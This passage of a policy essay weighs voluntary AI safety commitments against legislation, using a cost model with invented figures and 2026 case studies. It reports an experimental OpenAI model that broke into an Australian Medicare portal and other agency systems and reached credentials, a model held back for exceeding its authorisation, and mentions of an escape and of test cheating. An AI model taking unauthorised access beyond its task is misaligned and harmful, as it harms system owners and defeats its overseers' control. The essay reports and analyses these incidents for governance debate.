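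The company may also be liable for deception, because it has told customers that it completes the testing. If the breach comes to light, a state has a 20% chance of winning $150 million in penalties. This adds $30 million to the amount in brackets and raises the expected loss to 0.5 × $90 million, or $45 million. The company now does the testing, even though nobody can sue over its promise to the government.

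But the company has a third option, which is to change "four weeks" to "an appropriate period" before the launch. Suppose the change attracts some criticism, loses the company $10 million in business and makes the law one percentage point more likely, which adds an expected cost of $6 million.

| Option (invented figures) | Cost without deception liability | Cost with deception liability |
|---|---|---|
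| Keep the promise | $40 million | $40 million |
| Break it quietly | $30 million | $45 million |
| Rewrite it first | $16 million | $16 million |

Deception liability makes secretly breaking a commitment unattractive, but rewriting the commitment is the cheapest option in both columns. With these numbers, a government that wanted the testing done would have to make rewriting more expensive, for instance by requiring several months' notice so that the old commitment still covered the next release.

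The model also helps explain why a real threat of legislation can fail to change a company's behaviour. The threat's effect depends on d, the amount by which a breach raises the chance of a law, rather than on how likely the law is overall. If a government has ruled out legislation, or has decided to legislate whatever companies do, d is close to zero. A company may also hope that its competitors will behave well enough to prevent the law.

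Some companies may not fear legislation. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report incidents caused by their agents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech television report based on Reuters. If they meant it, the threat of such a duty gave them no reason to report voluntarily.

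Defenders of voluntary commitments could choose a larger value for R. A developer that sells mostly to businesses could plausibly lose far more than $30 million if banks and hospitals stopped trusting it, and a large enough loss would make breaking the promise the most expensive choice. Rewriting the promise would not necessarily be expensive, because customers may forgive a company that announces a change.

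### Changing the promise first

The *AI Safety Index* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached specified dangers. The best-known case is Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which one reviewer thought had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The Seoul commitments were open to the same problem from the start, because each company sets its own risk thresholds in its framework. A company can raise a threshold and release a model it would otherwise have had to hold back, without violating the commitments.

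Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. Neither company's proposal specifies what would trigger the pause or who would decide that it had begun. It is hard to imagine evidence that would prove either company had broken this new pledge, whereas an outsider could have noticed a breach of Anthropic's original one.

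The companies can reply that tests and risks change quickly, so a promise that can't be revised would soon be unwise. They also revised their pledges publicly, which let critics respond, but the criticism seems to have done them little harm. Anthropic received the same C+ in July 2026 as it had the previous winter, before it dropped its pause pledge, and it still ranked first. The index covers much else, and Anthropic may have improved in other areas. Still, the result gave other companies no reason to expect serious consequences for abandoning a major safety promise.

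### The model OpenAI held back

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. No court or agency is known to have ordered OpenAI to hold it back.

This counts against the view that developers give up a release only when the law forces them to, because OpenAI was competing with Anthropic and Google for customers and a new flagship model would have helped.

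But it is also poor evidence for the five-premise argument. OpenAI's own staff found the problem, and there is no sign that an outside reviewer or public ranking played any part. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since customers would probably have disliked an agent that exceeded its instructions. California was already investigating the Hugging Face attack, and another escape by an OpenAI model would have strengthened the state's case.

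OpenAI's decision may also have been less voluntary than it looked. SB 53 would have made the release unlawful if OpenAI's safety framework called for safeguards that the model lacked, and the Safety and Security Committee could have stopped the release. It isn't public whether the committee or the company's lawyers influenced the decision. OpenAI could have made the same decision because of its promises, the law, its customers or the sincere concern of its staff.

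The sacrifice was temporary, since OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December. The public waited only weeks for a new model. If OpenAI used that time to fix the fault, the delay achieved what a good safety process should. Gray Swan's low figure for cheating is encouraging, but a model that doesn't cheat on tests might still exceed its authority elsewhere.

### The intrusion Australia learned of late

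In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, OpenAI asked an experimental model to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. A News reports OpenAI's account of what followed. The model had trouble getting the data, so it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It examined source code and reached internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen any patient's records. OpenAI's models also accessed the systems of three other Australian agencies.

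OpenAI discovered the intrusion in mid-August, while checking old training runs after the Hugging Face attack. It did not tell the Australian government until September. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Sam Altman early that month, but the government received formal notice only a week later, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public on 24 September. Five days later, OpenAI apologised and admitted it "should have handled our response better".

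The delay is a serious argument against relying on companies to report, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have broken a specific promise. In 2023 it had committed only to "work toward" sharing information with companies and governments, and it had told the *AI Safety Index* that it had no written duty to notify anyone. Wang and colleagues had nevertheless given OpenAI full marks on its information-sharing commitment, mainly because it belonged to the right forums and had an agreement with the American testing institute. That score did not indicate how quickly Australia would hear of an intrusion.

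SB 53 would not have helped either. Nobody was hurt, so the intrusion probably fell outside California's definition of a reportable incident.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. It plans a regulator that can evaluate models independently and impose "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Officials will also consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which should make them less afraid to come forward.

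Mandatory AI incident reporting is not yet law in Australia. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) treats it as settled, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation, which is only to "consider" it. The government intends to introduce a bill in 2027 and has not published the review's findings. OpenAI is not expected to face penalties for the June intrusion, which Albanese called minor.

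A reporting deadline would have fixed only part of the problem. Under a 15-day deadline like California's, counted from when OpenAI discovered the intrusion, the company would have had to tell Australia by about the end of August, before Marles met Altman. But the deadline would not have shortened the roughly two months OpenAI took to notice what its model had done. That would take a duty to monitor models during training. The government was slow too. Services Australia, which runs the portal, took four days to investigate and tell the country's cybersecurity agency.

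OpenAI both shelved the release and made the late report, so the difference probably has little to do with some companies caring more about safety than others. If it had released a faulty GPT-6.1 Astra, customers would have seen the model misbehave and known whom to blame. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have discovered the intrusion, so delaying the report carried less immediate risk. In the model's terms, q was high for the release and low for the intrusion. Voluntary restraint is therefore least reliable for incidents that only the developer knows about, which are also the ones governments most need companies to report.

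### Whether promises delay laws

Critics also object that voluntary schemes can do harm even when companies keep their promises, because a legislature that sees companies acting may feel less need to pass a law. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a firm agrees to bear some cost now largely because the deal removes the risk of a more expensive law later.

When a voluntary commitment delays legislation, the delay can weaken the commitment. Suppose six developers agree to outside audits because Congress is threatening to require them, and Congress then moves on to other matters. The developers have avoided a legal requirement, and if nobody expects Congress to return to the issue, they have less reason to pay for thorough audits.

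American experience gives this worry some support. The 2023 signatories meant their commitments as a stopgap, but more than three years later no federal statute has replaced them, and opponents have blocked a bill to review frontier models. The commitments are not the only cause, though. Congress has failed to pass laws on many subjects where companies promised nothing, and the change of president probably mattered more than the commitments did.

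Defenders reply that voluntary schemes make later legislation easier, and they have a good case when it comes to safety frameworks. By the time California's legislators voted for SB 53, they could read several frameworks and see that publishing one had not ruined any developer. Without those examples, they would have had to work out for themselves what a framework should contain and guess what it would cost developers.

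Companies that make voluntary promises may also ask for laws, because a company that has spent money on a safeguard has an interest in making its competitors do the same. Zvi reports that a second essay by Dario Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, sets out five elements that AI legislation should include, along with steps Anthropic has already taken alone.

A voluntary scheme can speed up a law, but it can also make it more likely that the law will require what companies already do. California adopted the companies' document and kept its main weakness, which is that each developer chooses its own thresholds. The companies had shown that publishing a plan was feasible, but not that anyone could enforce a common limit, and the legislature did not set one.

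Australia moved much faster without building on a voluntary reporting scheme. The government accepted the review 47 days after Albanese's disclosure. The intrusion may have changed what a planned law would contain more than it made the government want to pass one, since The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported the day after the disclosure that AI laws expected from 2027 might include mandatory reporting. Even so, an embarrassing incident seems to have done more to advance reporting rules there than years of general promises to share information.

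When drafting the commitment, a government can reduce the risk of delay by including an expiry date or by publishing a bill that it will introduce if companies miss a stated target. A breach would then visibly raise the chance of a law, which the threat of legislation depends on. The Accord has no such provision, so a company that misses its December deadline cannot tell whether Congress is any more likely to act.
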